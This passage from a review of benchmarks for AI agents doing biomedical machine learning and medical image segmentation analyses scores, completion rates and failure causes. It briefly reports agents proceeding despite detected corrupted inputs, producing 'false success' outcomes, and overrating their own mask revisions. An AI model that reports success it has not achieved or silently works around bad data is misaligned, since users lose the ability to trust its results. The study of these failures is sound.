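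The low score for phenotype-disease has more varied causes. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues also ran BioDyad for 12 hours on these tasks and tracked the best test score among the models it had produced so far. Choosing models by test score slightly inflates the results, but they still show which tasks benefited from more time. For predicting the severity of COVID-19, the best score rose from 0.407 after two hours to 0.603 after 12. For predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, it rose only from 0.469 to 0.474. That task has three possible outcomes, so guessing would score about 0.33. The two-hour limit seems to have lowered the COVID-19 score, while the diabetes outcome is probably hard to predict from the available information.

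High scores in chemical biology also partly reflect the scale. After two hours, BioDyad scored 0.898 for predicting how strongly molecules bind to hERG, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80. The model is good, but its correlation sounds less impressive than its score. Weak models also have scores much higher than their correlations. In one BioDyad experiment on how cells respond to unfamiliar drugs, adding information about how the drugs work raised the validation correlation from 0.102 to 0.115, which is a change from 0.551 to 0.557 on the common scale.

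The benchmarks' different scales also help to explain why drug tasks look easy on BioXArena and hard on BioML-bench. BioXArena measures how well a model predicts, while BioML-bench ranks it against human leaderboard entries. AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.87 would both be respectable scores on BioXArena, but on BioML-bench's hERG leaderboard, AutoScientists beat 14 per cent of human entries with an AUROC of 0.803 and 86 per cent with 0.867. In a field where experts have already built good models, an agent can therefore score high on BioXArena and low on BioML-bench.

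### How much of an agent's gain is just finishing?

Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues tested four scaffolds with three backbone models on all 76 tasks. They also report a one-shot baseline, which keeps only the first attempt in BioXArena's own basic scaffold. The figures are penalised scores.

| Backbone model | One-shot | BioXArena scaffold | Biomni | MLEvolve | BioDyad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.472 | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.738 |
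| GLM-5.1 | 0.198 | 0.601 | 0.609 | 0.662 | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.117 | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.701 |

BioDyad completes nearly all the tasks with each model, but the first attempts often fail. Dividing the one-shot score by the completion rate gives the average quality of the attempts that worked:

| Backbone model | First attempts that worked | Completion rate | Mean score when completed |
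|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 of 76 | 68.4% | 0.690 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21 of 76 | 27.6% | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 14 of 76 | 18.4% | 0.636 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the first attempts that worked had a mean score of 0.690, and three of the four scaffolds score between 0.685 and 0.738 over all tasks. Much of what the agents add is therefore completion. To put a number on it, let $R$ be the completion rate and $q$ the mean score on completed tasks, with subscript $a$ for the agent and $o$ for one-shot. The agent's gain then has two parts:

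$$R_a q_a - R_o q_o = \underbrace{(R_a - R_o)\,q_o}_{\text{from completion}} + \underbrace{R_a\,(q_a - q_o)}_{\text{from quality}}$$

If BioDyad completed every task, completing more tasks would account for 0.218 of its total gain of 0.266, or 82 per cent. The share would be 89 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. For GLM-5.1, the share would be slightly over 100 per cent, because the successful one-shot attempts had a higher mean score than BioDyad did across all tasks.

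Given that last result, the first attempts probably succeeded on easier tasks. Chemical biology, where scores are highest, makes up about a tenth of the benchmark but accounts for 30 per cent of GLM-5.1's one-shot points. For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure is only 13 per cent, so its 0.690 is less distorted by this imbalance, though easy tasks within each field could still be over-represented. If so, the agents would have improved quality by more than the calculation suggests. Comparing one-shot code with each agent on only the 52 tasks that both completed would avoid this problem, but Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues do not report that comparison.

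The scale also overstates the value of completing a task. Judging by the metrics in the task list, random predictions would score about 0.5 on 43 of the 76 tasks, again assuming that rank correlations are converted like the others. An agent that submitted valid but random predictions for every task would therefore average at least 0.28, well above the one-shot scores of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

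BioML-bench gives almost the opposite result. In Martinek and colleagues' 2026 tests, 55.6 per cent of the one-shot runs in protein engineering completed, and the completed runs beat only 6 per cent of the human entries on average, while Agentomics completed every run and beat 76 per cent. By the same calculation, completion accounts for about 4 per cent of Agentomics' gain over one-shot runs in protein engineering, and about 19 per cent in drug discovery, where 48.1 per cent of one-shot runs completed.

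Agentomics had eight hours to improve its models and BioDyad had two, which may explain part of the difference. The scoring scales probably matter too, because an ordinary working model gets most of the available points on BioXArena but may not beat anyone on BioML-bench. For someone who needs any reasonable model, most of an agent's benefit would come from its ability to fix broken code, but matching specialists would depend on the hours of improvement that come afterwards.

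### Why no agent leads in every field

BioDyad has the highest average with each backbone model but does not lead in every field. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it leads in only two of the nine fields. The basic BioXArena scaffold leads in four (structure, chemical biology, phenotype-disease and imaging), and MLEvolve leads in three (sequence, network biology and text). BioDyad leads in five fields with GLM-5.1 and in eight with DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The choice of scaffold seems to matter less when the backbone model is stronger, as was the case on Kaggle competitions. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to DeepSeek-V4 Flash lowered the basic scaffold's score by 0.289 and BioDyad's by only 0.037.

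Some of these leads are too small to show a real difference between scaffolds. In chemical biology with GPT-5.6 Sol, the top three scaffolds are within 0.006 of each other. Most fields have only eight tasks, and the main comparison has one run per task, so failing a single task that would have scored 0.8 lowers such a field's average by 0.1. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues repeated 18 of the tasks three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. BioDyad came first again with 0.711, but the basic scaffold scored 0.699 and now beat MLEvolve, which scored 0.688. Dividing each scaffold's mean score by its completion rate gives its mean on the tasks it completed, which is between 0.73 and 0.76 for all four.

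Even BioDyad's overall lead comes mostly from one field. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beats MLEvolve by 0.179 on perturbation dynamics. On the other 68 tasks, BioDyad averages 0.734 and MLEvolve 0.729. BioDyad's biomedical knowledge may help with perturbations, since the test drugs or genes can be absent from the training data. But in the drug experiment above, drug knowledge added less than 0.01 to the score. Getting two or three failed runs to succeed would have had a far larger effect.

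Other scores in perturbation dynamics also suggest failed runs. An agent whose predictions had no skill on the seven correlation tasks would still average about 0.44 in this field. GPT-5.4 in the basic scaffold scored 0.391 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.214, so some of their submissions were probably invalid. Low averages in perturbation dynamics therefore more likely reflect runs that produced no valid submission, whereas those in network biology mostly reflect working models that predict poorly.

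Tasks also differ in which agent design suits them. Gao and colleagues varied the number of agents in AutoScientists. Nine agents did best on hERG, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.780 for two agents, while two did best on the spike protein, with a rank correlation of 0.874 against 0.506 for 14. They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the analysts, the AUROC on hERG fell to 0.738. Stopping the agents from commenting on each other's work did the most harm on a task about how drugs bind to proteins in blood, and making them work alone did the most harm on cell communication. These are mostly single runs, so the exact order could change, but a design that suits one dataset can clearly be a poor choice for another.

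No agent specialised for biology does best on every task. Biomni has biomedical tools and data, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it has the lowest BioXArena average of the four scaffolds. *BIABench* (2026) tested three general coding agents and three biology agents on 16 image-analysis tasks in biology. A general agent had the best score, or tied for it, on 14 of them. Some of the specialised agents were designed to work with a human, so running alone put them at a disadvantage. Scores varied much more between tasks than between agents. Counting small spots in three-dimensional images was among the hardest tasks, with a score of 0.05.

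*BixBench3* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that ask agents to reproduce analyses from published biology studies. The average scores of GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 differed by only 0.02, but on one task GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks but averaged only 0.41 because it put some output in the wrong format on three tasks. The model with the highest average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular dataset, and another model may rank lower only because of a formatting error.

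### Do mixed data lower the scores?

BioXArena's reported scores don't show whether mixing modalities makes a task harder. The benchmark seems well suited to testing this, since 46 of its 76 tasks mix modalities and 30 do not, but Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues do not report separate averages for the two groups. They report scores by field, and most fields could contain both kinds of task.

The task list gives some indirect evidence that mixed data can go with either high or fairly low scores. Several single-cell tasks link different measurements of the same cells, such as gene activity and surface proteins, or require the agent to match cells across two kinds of measurement. BioDyad scores 0.861 in the single-cell field, its second-highest result. The text-integrated tasks, which pair language with images, heart recordings, molecules or sequences, average 0.671. The two lowest-scoring fields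 are network biology and phenotype-disease, and their scores suggest that the answers are hard to predict whatever the data format.

Even a direct comparison of the two groups could be misleading. If the multimodal group had more tasks scored by accuracy, it would have a lower no-skill score and could look harder for that reason alone. A more informative test would give agents the same task with and without one of its modalities, and record completion and prediction quality separately. Completion would fall if the extra modality caused more crashes. If agents could load the modality but not use it, completion would stay the same and predictions would not improve.

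The size of a dataset may matter more than its mix of data types. In *BixBench3*, models scored an average of 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Larger studies may also involve harder questions, so size may not be the only cause. The *BixBench3* tasks require analysis but not necessarily model training, which would take more time and memory.

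## What happens with medical images?

BioML-bench has only four imaging tasks, too few to draw many conclusions about medical images. Kenia and colleagues included 20 in ReX-MLE, and the agents they tested in December 2025 did very badly. Almost every run produced a submission that could be scored, so the main problem was poor predictions. Agents from 2026 have closed much of the gap, but they are still far behind on a few kinds of task.

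### Scans, slides and the Dice score

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of flat slices, which together form a three-dimensional grid of small blocks called voxels. A scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 points has about 79 million voxels. That is usually too many for a neural network to train on at once, so engineers train it on smaller pieces of the scan and join the predictions afterwards. Voxel shape also varies. One hospital's voxels may measure 1 mm on every side, while another's are 0.5 mm wide and 5 mm deep. If a script assumes the voxels are cubes, a round tumour in the second scan will appear flattened.

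Scanners usually export DICOM files, often one per slice. Researchers tend to convert these to NIfTI, which stores the whole voxel grid in one file, with a header that gives the voxel size and the patient's orientation. A script that ignores the header often runs without an error, but the model then trains on distorted anatomy.

Pathology slides are flat but even larger, averaging about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels according to *HealthAgentBench* (2026). An agent has to find suspicious areas at low magnification and check them at high magnification.

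Eleven of the 20 tasks in ReX-MLE are segmentation tasks, in which a model marks every pixel or voxel that belongs to some structure, such as a tumour. The usual metric is the Dice score. If $P$ is the set of voxels that the model marks and $R$ is the set that an expert marked, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Suppose a stroke has damaged 1,000 voxels in a scan of ten million. A model that marks 1,000 voxels, 800 of them correctly, scores 0.8. One that marks 99,000 voxels, including the whole lesion, scores 0.02. A model that marks nothing scores 0, even though it labels 99.99 per cent of the voxels correctly.

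### The results in 2025

The tasks come from ten competitions on Grand Challenge, a website for medical-imaging contests, and cover eight kinds of image. Kenia and colleagues tested three scaffolds, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent. In R&D-Agent, one module proposes ideas and another writes and repairs the code. All three used GPT-5 and had 24 hours per task on an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. For most tasks, the agent had to deliver a folder of prediction files, such as a NIfTI mask for every patient.

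| Task | Metric | AIDE | ML-Master | R&D-Agent | Leading human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke lesions in MRI | Dice | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Aorta in CT | Dice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Tissue types in melanoma (first track) | Dice | Failed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Brain arteries in MRI | Dice | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Cleaning up ultrasound images | Local correlation | 0.11 | 0.13 | Failed | 0.91 |
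| Rating the quality of CT images | Sum of three correlations | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.74 |

Ranked against at most ten leading human entries per task, AIDE had a mean percentile of 9.1 over all 20 tasks, ML-Master 4.5 and R&D-Agent 12.2. Of the 60 runs, 57 (95 per cent) were completed, but 32 of those ranked at the 0th percentile.

In AIDE's stroke masks, the number of separate lesions was off by an average of 59 per patient, compared with about two for the leading human entry. ML-Master's masks did not overlap with the real lesions at all.

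R&D-Agent's much higher score of 0.73 on brain arteries put it at only the 3rd percentile. The task is to label the arteries that form a ring at the base of the brain, and doctors care about how these arteries connect. R&D-Agent got the connections at the front of the ring right in 8 per cent of scans, compared with 89 per cent for the leading human entry. A break in an artery's mask hardly affects the Dice score if the mask still covers most of the artery.

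A fault in the output files, such as the wrong label numbers, seems a more likely cause of the zeros for melanoma than the inability to handle gigapixel slides that Kenia and colleagues suggest, although the published results do not settle it. *A novel dataset for nuclei and tissue segmentation in melanoma* (Schuiveling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, taken from regions that people had already selected from the slides. Each image has about one ten-thousandth as many pixels as an average whole slide. A score of exactly zero is also strange for a merely weak model, since labelling every pixel as tumour would overlap with some of the right answer.

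The agents came closest to human level at rating CT images. This was the only task where the submission was just a CSV file, which Kenia and colleagues take as a sign that agents do best when the submission is simple. They also suspect that the metric rewards general properties of an image more than an understanding of diagnostic quality. One task is weak evidence for either view. The task was also easy because the model had to produce only one number per image, much as in many Kaggle photograph competitions.

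### Was the problem knowledge, time or the model?

Kenia and colleagues went back to 11 medical competitions in MLE-bench to test whether the agents lacked knowledge. They ran the agents with and without the first-place team's report, which describes the winning method but does not include the full code. One competition, on spotting cancer in small tissue images, had no report, but AIDE and ML-Master beat the human gold standard there without one.

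Without the reports, the agents also did fairly well on two other competitions for classifying 2D images, one on chest X-rays and one on skin cancer. All three competitions are in MLE-bench Lite. Results on segmentation and detection were much worse. On a kidney-tissue competition, the best of the three agents had a Dice score of 0.13, while the human standard was 0.95.

The reports mostly did not help. Across 30 comparisons (three agents on ten competitions), the result improved in nine, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in five. No agent given a report reached the human standard. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents could not do the engineering needed to implement a known method. That is plausible for the agents of 2025, but a winning method may be too large to build and train in the time allowed. An agent that attempts it could then do worse than one that tries something simpler.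 Some of the changes may also be chance, since the paper gives only one score for each condition.

Kenia and colleagues also gave the agents three days instead of one on four of the ReX-MLE tasks. The main gain in percentile was R&D-Agent's rise from the 50th to the 83rd on CT quality. AIDE's mean percentile over the four tasks fell. On the stroke task, Dice rose from 0.04 to 0.18 for AIDE, from 0.00 to 0.36 for ML-Master and from 0.02 to 0.04 for R&D-Agent. Only R&D-Agent's percentile improved on that task, to the 25th, although its Dice score was by far the lowest. The percentile averages the ranks on four metrics, including Dice.

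The last experiment changed the backbone model on the same four tasks. R&D-Agent could not run with the other models, so the comparison covers only AIDE and ML-Master.

| Task | Scaffold | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Leading human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke lesions (Dice) | AIDE | 0.04 | Failed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| | ML-Master | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.65 | |
| Abnormal teeth (average precision) | AIDE | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
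| | ML-Master | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 | |
| Which brain arteries are present (accuracy) | AIDE | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| | ML-Master | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| CT quality (sum of correlations) | AIDE | 2.62 | 2.70 | 1.12 | 2.74 |
| | ML-Master | 2.50 | 2.62 | Failed | |

Kenia and colleagues call the effect of the model "second-order" compared with the limits of the scaffolds. The stroke results are hard to reconcile with this. Changing the model raised ML-Master's overlap score from zero to 0.65, more than four-fifths of the leading human score, with the same scaffold and time limit. Its percentile rose only to the 25th because the comparison group consists of the best human entries. The claim is better supported for teeth and brain arteries, where no model brought either scaffold near the human score. No model was best on every task, and Claude did best on stroke but worst on CT quality.

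### What the human winners did

Some of the best evidence about how people win these contests comes from *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023), which covers all 80 competitions held at two imaging conferences in 2021. The typical leader of a winning team had a doctorate and five years of experience in biomedical image analysis. Highly ranked teams stood out for designing their methods around the metric and studying the cases that their models got wrong. The organisers judged that only 11 per cent of the winning algorithms had completely solved the problem.

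Kenia and colleagues took 13 winning strategies from that study and looked for them in the logs of all 60 agent runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, R&D-Agent scored highest by a wide margin, with 0.66 for using medical knowledge and 0.60 for analysing failures. AIDE scored 0.20 for designing around the metric, and ML-Master scored 0.02 for knowing the state of the art. All three scored at or near zero on tuning data augmentation (altering training images to create variety), combining models and using outside data.

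These scores may be unreliable because GPT-5 assigned them, and Kenia and colleagues do not report checking its judgements against a human expert's. GPT-5 gave a point only for explicit evidence in the log, so a scaffold that writes out its reasoning has an advantage over one that does the same thing without writing it out. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the judge saw the agents' code, where choices about augmentation would be easiest to find. R&D-Agent's strategy scores were much higher, but its mean percentile was only slightly better.

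The agents typically used only 10 to 20 per cent of the GPU's memory while training. People would normally use the rest for larger batches of images or to run several experiments at once, but these scaffolds ran one experiment at a time.

The agents also often overlooked nnU-Net, the standard tool for medical segmentation. nnU-Net measures properties of a dataset, such as image size, voxel spacing and brightness, and uses them to decide how to resample the scans, how large the training blocks should be and how to set up the network. It then trains the model and produces the masks. It therefore automates many of the decisions about three-dimensional data that an agent would otherwise have to get right itself. Kenia and colleagues argue that agents can find such tools but cannot judge when one suits the task.

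Ready-made components can greatly increase an agent's completion rate. In *M³Builder* (2025), Feng, Zheng and colleagues report a completion rate of 94.3 per cent on their own medical-imaging tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Kenia and colleagues attribute this high rate to the system's medical templates and doubt that it would carry over to problems the templates do not fit.

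### Does the gap persist in 2026?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues ran a new system, AMID, on all 20 ReX-MLE tasks in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (July 2026). Its agents inspect the data, list suitable methods and try several in parallel, then concentrate on the most promising. A separate reviewer checks the data split, the metric and the output files before any result counts. AMID also starts with a library that includes nnU-Net and a catalogue of pretrained medical models. Each run had 24 hours and a GPU with 48 GB of memory, less than the agents had in 2025.

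With GPT-5.5, AMID produced a valid result on every task. It beat the best of the three original agents on 19 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other. Its Dice scores were 0.71 for stroke lesions and 0.91 for the aorta, close to the leading human scores of 0.79 and 0.92. AMID used nnU-Net-style methods for both. It exceeded the human score on finding abnormal teeth and on outlining cells under a microscope, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. The human scores come from the competitions' own hidden test sets, whereas ReX-MLE tests agents on part of the public data, which leaves them less to train on.

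They also reran the three older scaffolds with GPT-5.5 on three tasks, which helps separate the model's effect from the new system's. In the rows for the older scaffolds, the first figure is the 2025 result with GPT-5 and the second is the rerun with GPT-5.5.

| | Melanoma tissue (Dice) | Abnormal teeth (average precision) | Brain arteries present, MRI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Failed → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.33 → failed |
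| ML-Master | 0.00 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.39 |
| R&D-Agent | 0.00 → 0.52 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| AMID, GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| AMID, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Leading human entry | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

On melanoma tissue, the newer model accounts for most of the improvement, since R&D-Agent with GPT-5.5 scored within 0.04 of AMID with the same model. On teeth, the newer model made no difference to the older scaffolds' scores, and AMID scored about six times as high. Its solution combined a standard object detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw. A detector alone has trouble telling neighbouring teeth apart, but a tooth's position in the row identifies its number. Liu, Jiang and colleagues did not test AMID without its library or its reviewer, so the source of the gain on teeth is unclear.

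AMID still scored far below the human score on cleaning up ultrasound images, at 0.19 against 0.91. It dropped methods that might have done better for a safer one, because they learn slowly and their early results were unstable. It also did poorly at identifying which brain arteries are present. On CT scans, it fell back on a fixed layout of the arteries and had an accuracy of 0.33. Several of the older agents' results on this task were also 0.33, so they may also have come from models that gave much the same answer for every patient. In 2025, that score put an agent at the 25th or 33rd percentile.

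In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) submitted models to the official competition servers to be scored on the competitions' own test data. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and a researcher reviewed each stage and launched the experiments but did not edit the modelling code. On melanoma tissue, their model had a Dice score of 0.691, against the winner's 0.783, and ranked 6th of 15. They also ranked 6th of 15 at finding cell nuclei in the same images. In a skin-lesion competition, they ranked 31st of 125 among entries that used no outside data. The models took between two and seven days to develop, so the results are better evidence of what an agent and a supervisor can do together than of what an agent can do alone in 24 hours.

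Some runs still delivered nothing in early 2026. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Camyla*, collected 31 segmentation datasets published in 2025 and reduced nnU-Net to three commands, for preparing data, training and evaluation. Their system, Camyla, completed all 26 datasets they had held back for testing. General research agents with the same documentation completed between 12 (Codex with GPT-5.4) and 18 (Claude Code with Opus 4.6). However, the job was harder than fitting a standard model, because each agent had to implement a new research idea and could fail on that alone.

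By November, strong coding agents could segment medical images without nnU-Net. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, gave four agents labelled images, a CPU but no GPU, and up to eight hours to train neural networks from scratch. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On nine tasks with 2D images, the best programs had a mean Dice score of 0.602, almost the same as the 0.605 of an nnU-Net trained on a GPU. The median program scored 0.574, which is a better guide to what a user would get from a single run.

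The agents did less well on four tasks with three-dimensional scans, where their best neural networks averaged 0.664 and nnU-Net averaged 0.779. Part of this gap probably comes from the hardware, since three-dimensional networks need a lot of computation, and nnU-Net took a median of 27 GPU-hours to train per task. Older methods that use no neural network did slightly better than the agents' networks, with 0.685.

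Cao and colleagues then asked the agents to look at their programs' masks for new patients and correct them. This fixed some gross errors, but the agents were poor judges of their own changes. They rated the new mask higher in 91 per cent of the cases they revised, but the Dice score rose in only 50 per cent. In a separate experiment with 14 programs, some of which used no neural networks, the agents' visual review raised the mean Dice score from 0.659 to 0.689. When the researchers told the agents the true score after each attempt, the mean reached 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same images. A hospital could not supply that feedback for a new patient, because computing the score requires an expert's mask.

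## Why do runs end without a working model?

A run has many steps, and it can end without a working model if even one of them never works. The agent may misread the files, load more data than fits in memory, install the wrong version of a package or start training that cannot finish in time. It may also train a model but fail to save the output in the required form. Much of the evidence about these causes comes from biology benchmarks that test data analysis more than model training. The two share most of their steps, but an analysis may not involve hours of training on a GPU.

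### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a run has ten steps, and each works 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, all ten work in only $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about 11 per cent, of runs. One-shot code is in roughly this position, but an agent can try again after an error. If each attempt at a step works with probability $p$, and the agent makes up to $k$ attempts at each of $n$ steps, then

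$$P(\text{all steps work}) = \left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

With three attempts, each step works 99.2 per cent of the time, and the whole run works 92 per cent of the time.

This also assumes that attempts at a step are independent, so that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Often it is less likely, because the same backbone model makes every attempt and repeats the same mistake. If half of the failures have a cause that the agent can never fix, three attempts raise each step's success rate to only about 90 per cent, and the run's to 34 per cent. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, since a clear error message may make the second attempt more likely to work.

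Retries do not fix silent errors, which raise no message and so give the agent no reason to try again. Suppose a quarter of the failures are silent and the attempts are independent, as before. About 97 per cent of runs would then reach the end, but only 53 per cent would do so without an error. As agents get better at repairing crashes, silent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

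*BixBench3* allows a partial check on this arithmetic. Each of its 20 tasks requires reproducing 4 to 14 result files from a published study. In August 2026, 13 models reproduced on average 30 per cent of the files that come directly from the raw data, 44 per cent of those that need two stages of analysis, and 24 per cent of those that need three or more. If accumulating errors were the only cause of failure, the first figure would be the highest. It may be low because many first-stage files are large tables of counts that have to match the published numbers closely. The drop at the last stage is consistent with accumulating errors, but the later analyses may also be harder in themselves.

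### Files that the agent misreads

A script that looks up a column called "cell_type" will crash if the column is named "CellType" in the file. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the error message names the missing column. Mistakes about what the numbers mean are more dangerous, because the script can run without an error. For example, some single-cell files contain raw counts of molecules, and others contain logarithms of the counts. Suppose one gene has a count of 100 and another 10. Taking $\ln(1+x)$ gives 4.6 and 2.4. If the script takes the same logarithm again, it gets 1.7 and 1.2, which removes much of the difference between the genes.

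*BioAgent Bench* tested how well agents notice bad inputs in ten common bioinformatics tasks. With clean inputs, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every required step, and three other leading models completed more than 90 per cent of them. The researchers then damaged some of the input files. The agent identified the damage in seven of the ten tasks, but in four of those it tried to carry on anyway, for example by downloading a replacement reference file. In a task on cystic fibrosis, the agent did not notice that the researchers had scrambled the sample descriptions, and it delivered wrong results.

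The researchers also added decoy files that the agent should have ignored, but it used them in two tasks. In one, its script loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, which brought the wrong organism into the comparison. In the other, it searched a database of viruses when the task called for bacteria. They tested each change only once per task, so the counts are rough. Even with clean inputs, finished runs of the same task could give different answers. When GPT-5.2 did the same task four times, its lists of results had an average overlap of 0.43, where 1 means identical lists.

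Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *SciAgentArena* (2026), list the recurring failures of 18 agents on about 200 biomedical tasks, some of which involve prediction. The most widespread is too little inspection of the data, which appears in drug discovery, genetics, patient records and "omics" (large-scale measurements of genes and other molecules). The list shows where each failure occurs but not how often. The researchers recommend making inspection a compulsory stage. To address wrong assumptions about data structure, they suggest that the agent examine the objects its code has loaded and check the final output.

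### Too much data, the wrong software or too little time

Biological data can take up far more space in memory than on disk. Suppose a file covers 160,000 cells and 20,000 genes, and 90 per cent of its 3.2 billion entries are zero. Storing only the nonzero entries and their positions takes about 2.6 GB. Converting the data to an ordinary table takes one line of code but needs 12.8 GB at four bytes per entry, and keeping a second copy for adjusted values doubles that. If the memory runs out, the operating system may kill the program without a normal error message, leaving the agent no record of which line was responsible.

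In *BixBench3*, the agents had 128 GB of memory and the largest dataset was 241 GB, so they could not load it all at once. Memory may explain part of the low scores on the largest datasets, but it is unclear how much, because the LLM judge labelled each run's failures from a fixed list of ten that did not include running out of memory. The list did include analysing fewer samples than the task required, which was more common in low-scoring runs. Dropping samples can prevent a crash, but the result is then based on only part of the data.

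Software problems arise because a backbone model learns to program from code written at many different times, so it may call a function by a name that the installed version of a package no longer uses. Two packages may also need different versions of a third. Liu, Wang and colleagues found mismatched versions in both omics and drug discovery, and recommend that agents check versions before writing code. The agents in *BixBench3* had to install many specialist tools themselves, and unresolved installation problems were more common in the lowest-scoring runs.

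Training time is hard to predict before a script has run for a while. Suppose one pass through the data takes 40 minutes and the script makes 50 passes. Training would take more than 33 hours, so a 24-hour limit would stop it. If the script saves the model only at the end, the run ends without one, even if training was going well. An agent can avoid this by timing the first pass and by saving valid predictions from a simple model before it tries anything slow.

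### Missing output, early stops and repeated repairs

A run can also fail at the very end if the model formats its output incorrectly. On *BixBench3*, Claude Opus 5 made formatting errors that affected three tasks. The instructions for one task specified column names such as "col0_tpm", but the model used labels such as "Col-0", so the grading program treated the columns as missing. When the three tasks are excluded for every model, Claude Opus 5 rises from seventh place to second, scoring 0.455 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. A scientist could rename the columns in a minute, but a program that expects the specified names can't use the file.

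Some agents write the scripts or the plan and then finish without running the experiment. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover findings from machine-learning papers, has a category for this failure and another for the opposite one, in which an agent keeps launching unnecessary experiments or repeatedly tries to conclude without managing to stop.

Distracting instructions can make an agent stop early. *BioAgent Bench* added related but unnecessary text to the task descriptions, and the share of steps completed fell by an average of 28 percentage points. It fell from 100 per cent to zero on three tasks, where the agent kept restating the task and then gave up. On another task it rose by 75 points, which suggests that single runs vary a great deal. *BioAgent Bench* also reports, from a reading of some ordinary runs, that some open-weight models were more likely to stop early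 or get stuck repairing the same error, but these cases were not counted.

*BixBench3* reports 31 to 51 failure labels for each of the three best models across the 20 tasks, and 102 to 117 for each of the two worst. Early stopping was 2.0 times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and repetitive retry loops were 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 runs in the highest-scoring quarter, only one stopped early and none got stuck in a loop.

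These figures don't prove that early stops and retry loops caused the low scores. A run is labeled as stopping early only if a required file is missing, and a missing file automatically lowers the score. The label also covers runs that hit the time limit, so it mixes agents that gave up with agents that were too slow. The judge, GPT-5.5, also received a summary of each run's grades, which may have biased it toward finding faults in runs with low grades. The link between retry loops and low scores is more informative, because an agent can get out of a loop and still deliver every file.

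Newer models do only modestly better on these tasks. By the end of November 2026, the best score on *BixBench3* had risen to 0.523 (Gemini 4 Argon), from 0.480 in August.

### How often do agents fail to finish?

When the data and software are already prepared, strong agents nearly always finish. *NatureBench* has 90 tasks from published papers, and most of the tasks involve building a predictive model. The data include sequences, scans, single-cell measurements and molecular structures. Each task comes with a working software environment and a description of every file, and the agent can submit its output for scoring any number of times during a four-hour run. Each of the 12 models obtained a score on 93 to 100 per cent of the tasks.

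For ten of the models, the researchers classified the runs that fell short of the published result or had no valid score. They attributed 45.1 per cent of these to a poor choice of method, 24.4 per cent to too little time or computing power, and only 3.1 per cent to misunderstanding the task. But they had rejected papers with more than 50 GB of data and dropped about 70 of the 160 tasks they had prepared, many because the tasks themselves were defective. The high completion rates are therefore good evidence that mixed scientific data do not stop an agent when the files and software are in order, but much weaker evidence about how agents handle data straight from a laboratory.

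In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, 68.4 per cent of the runs that scored zero ended with the agent delivering a file in the right format, but the result failed a scientific check, such as whether it obeyed a physical conservation law. Another 28.2 per cent ran out of time, with weaker agents often repeating the same failed attempts. Few scored zero because of installation problems or crashes. Many of the tasks are simulations or searches for an optimal design, so the percentages may not apply to training models.

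### Does standardising the files help?

Huang, Tsoi and colleagues tested whether inconsistent single-cell files stop runs from finishing by removing the inconsistencies and checking whether more runs finished. Their system, HarmonyCell, gives an LLM the column names and some sample values from a file, and the LLM writes a mapping to a standard set of columns. A program then applies the mapping. Some entries rename a column, and others contain a short calculation, such as converting doses to a different unit or marking the cells that received only a solvent as the control group. The mapping also records whether the values are already logarithms, which guards against the silent error described above.

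Researchers compared HarmonyCell with two general agents in 20 trials. The task was to predict how cells respond to a drug or to having a gene switched off.

| Outcome | AIDE | R&D-Agent | HarmonyCell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in preparing the data | 35% | 45% | 0% |
| Error in the model | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| False success | 15% | 25% | 0% |
| Valid result | 0% | 0% | 95% |

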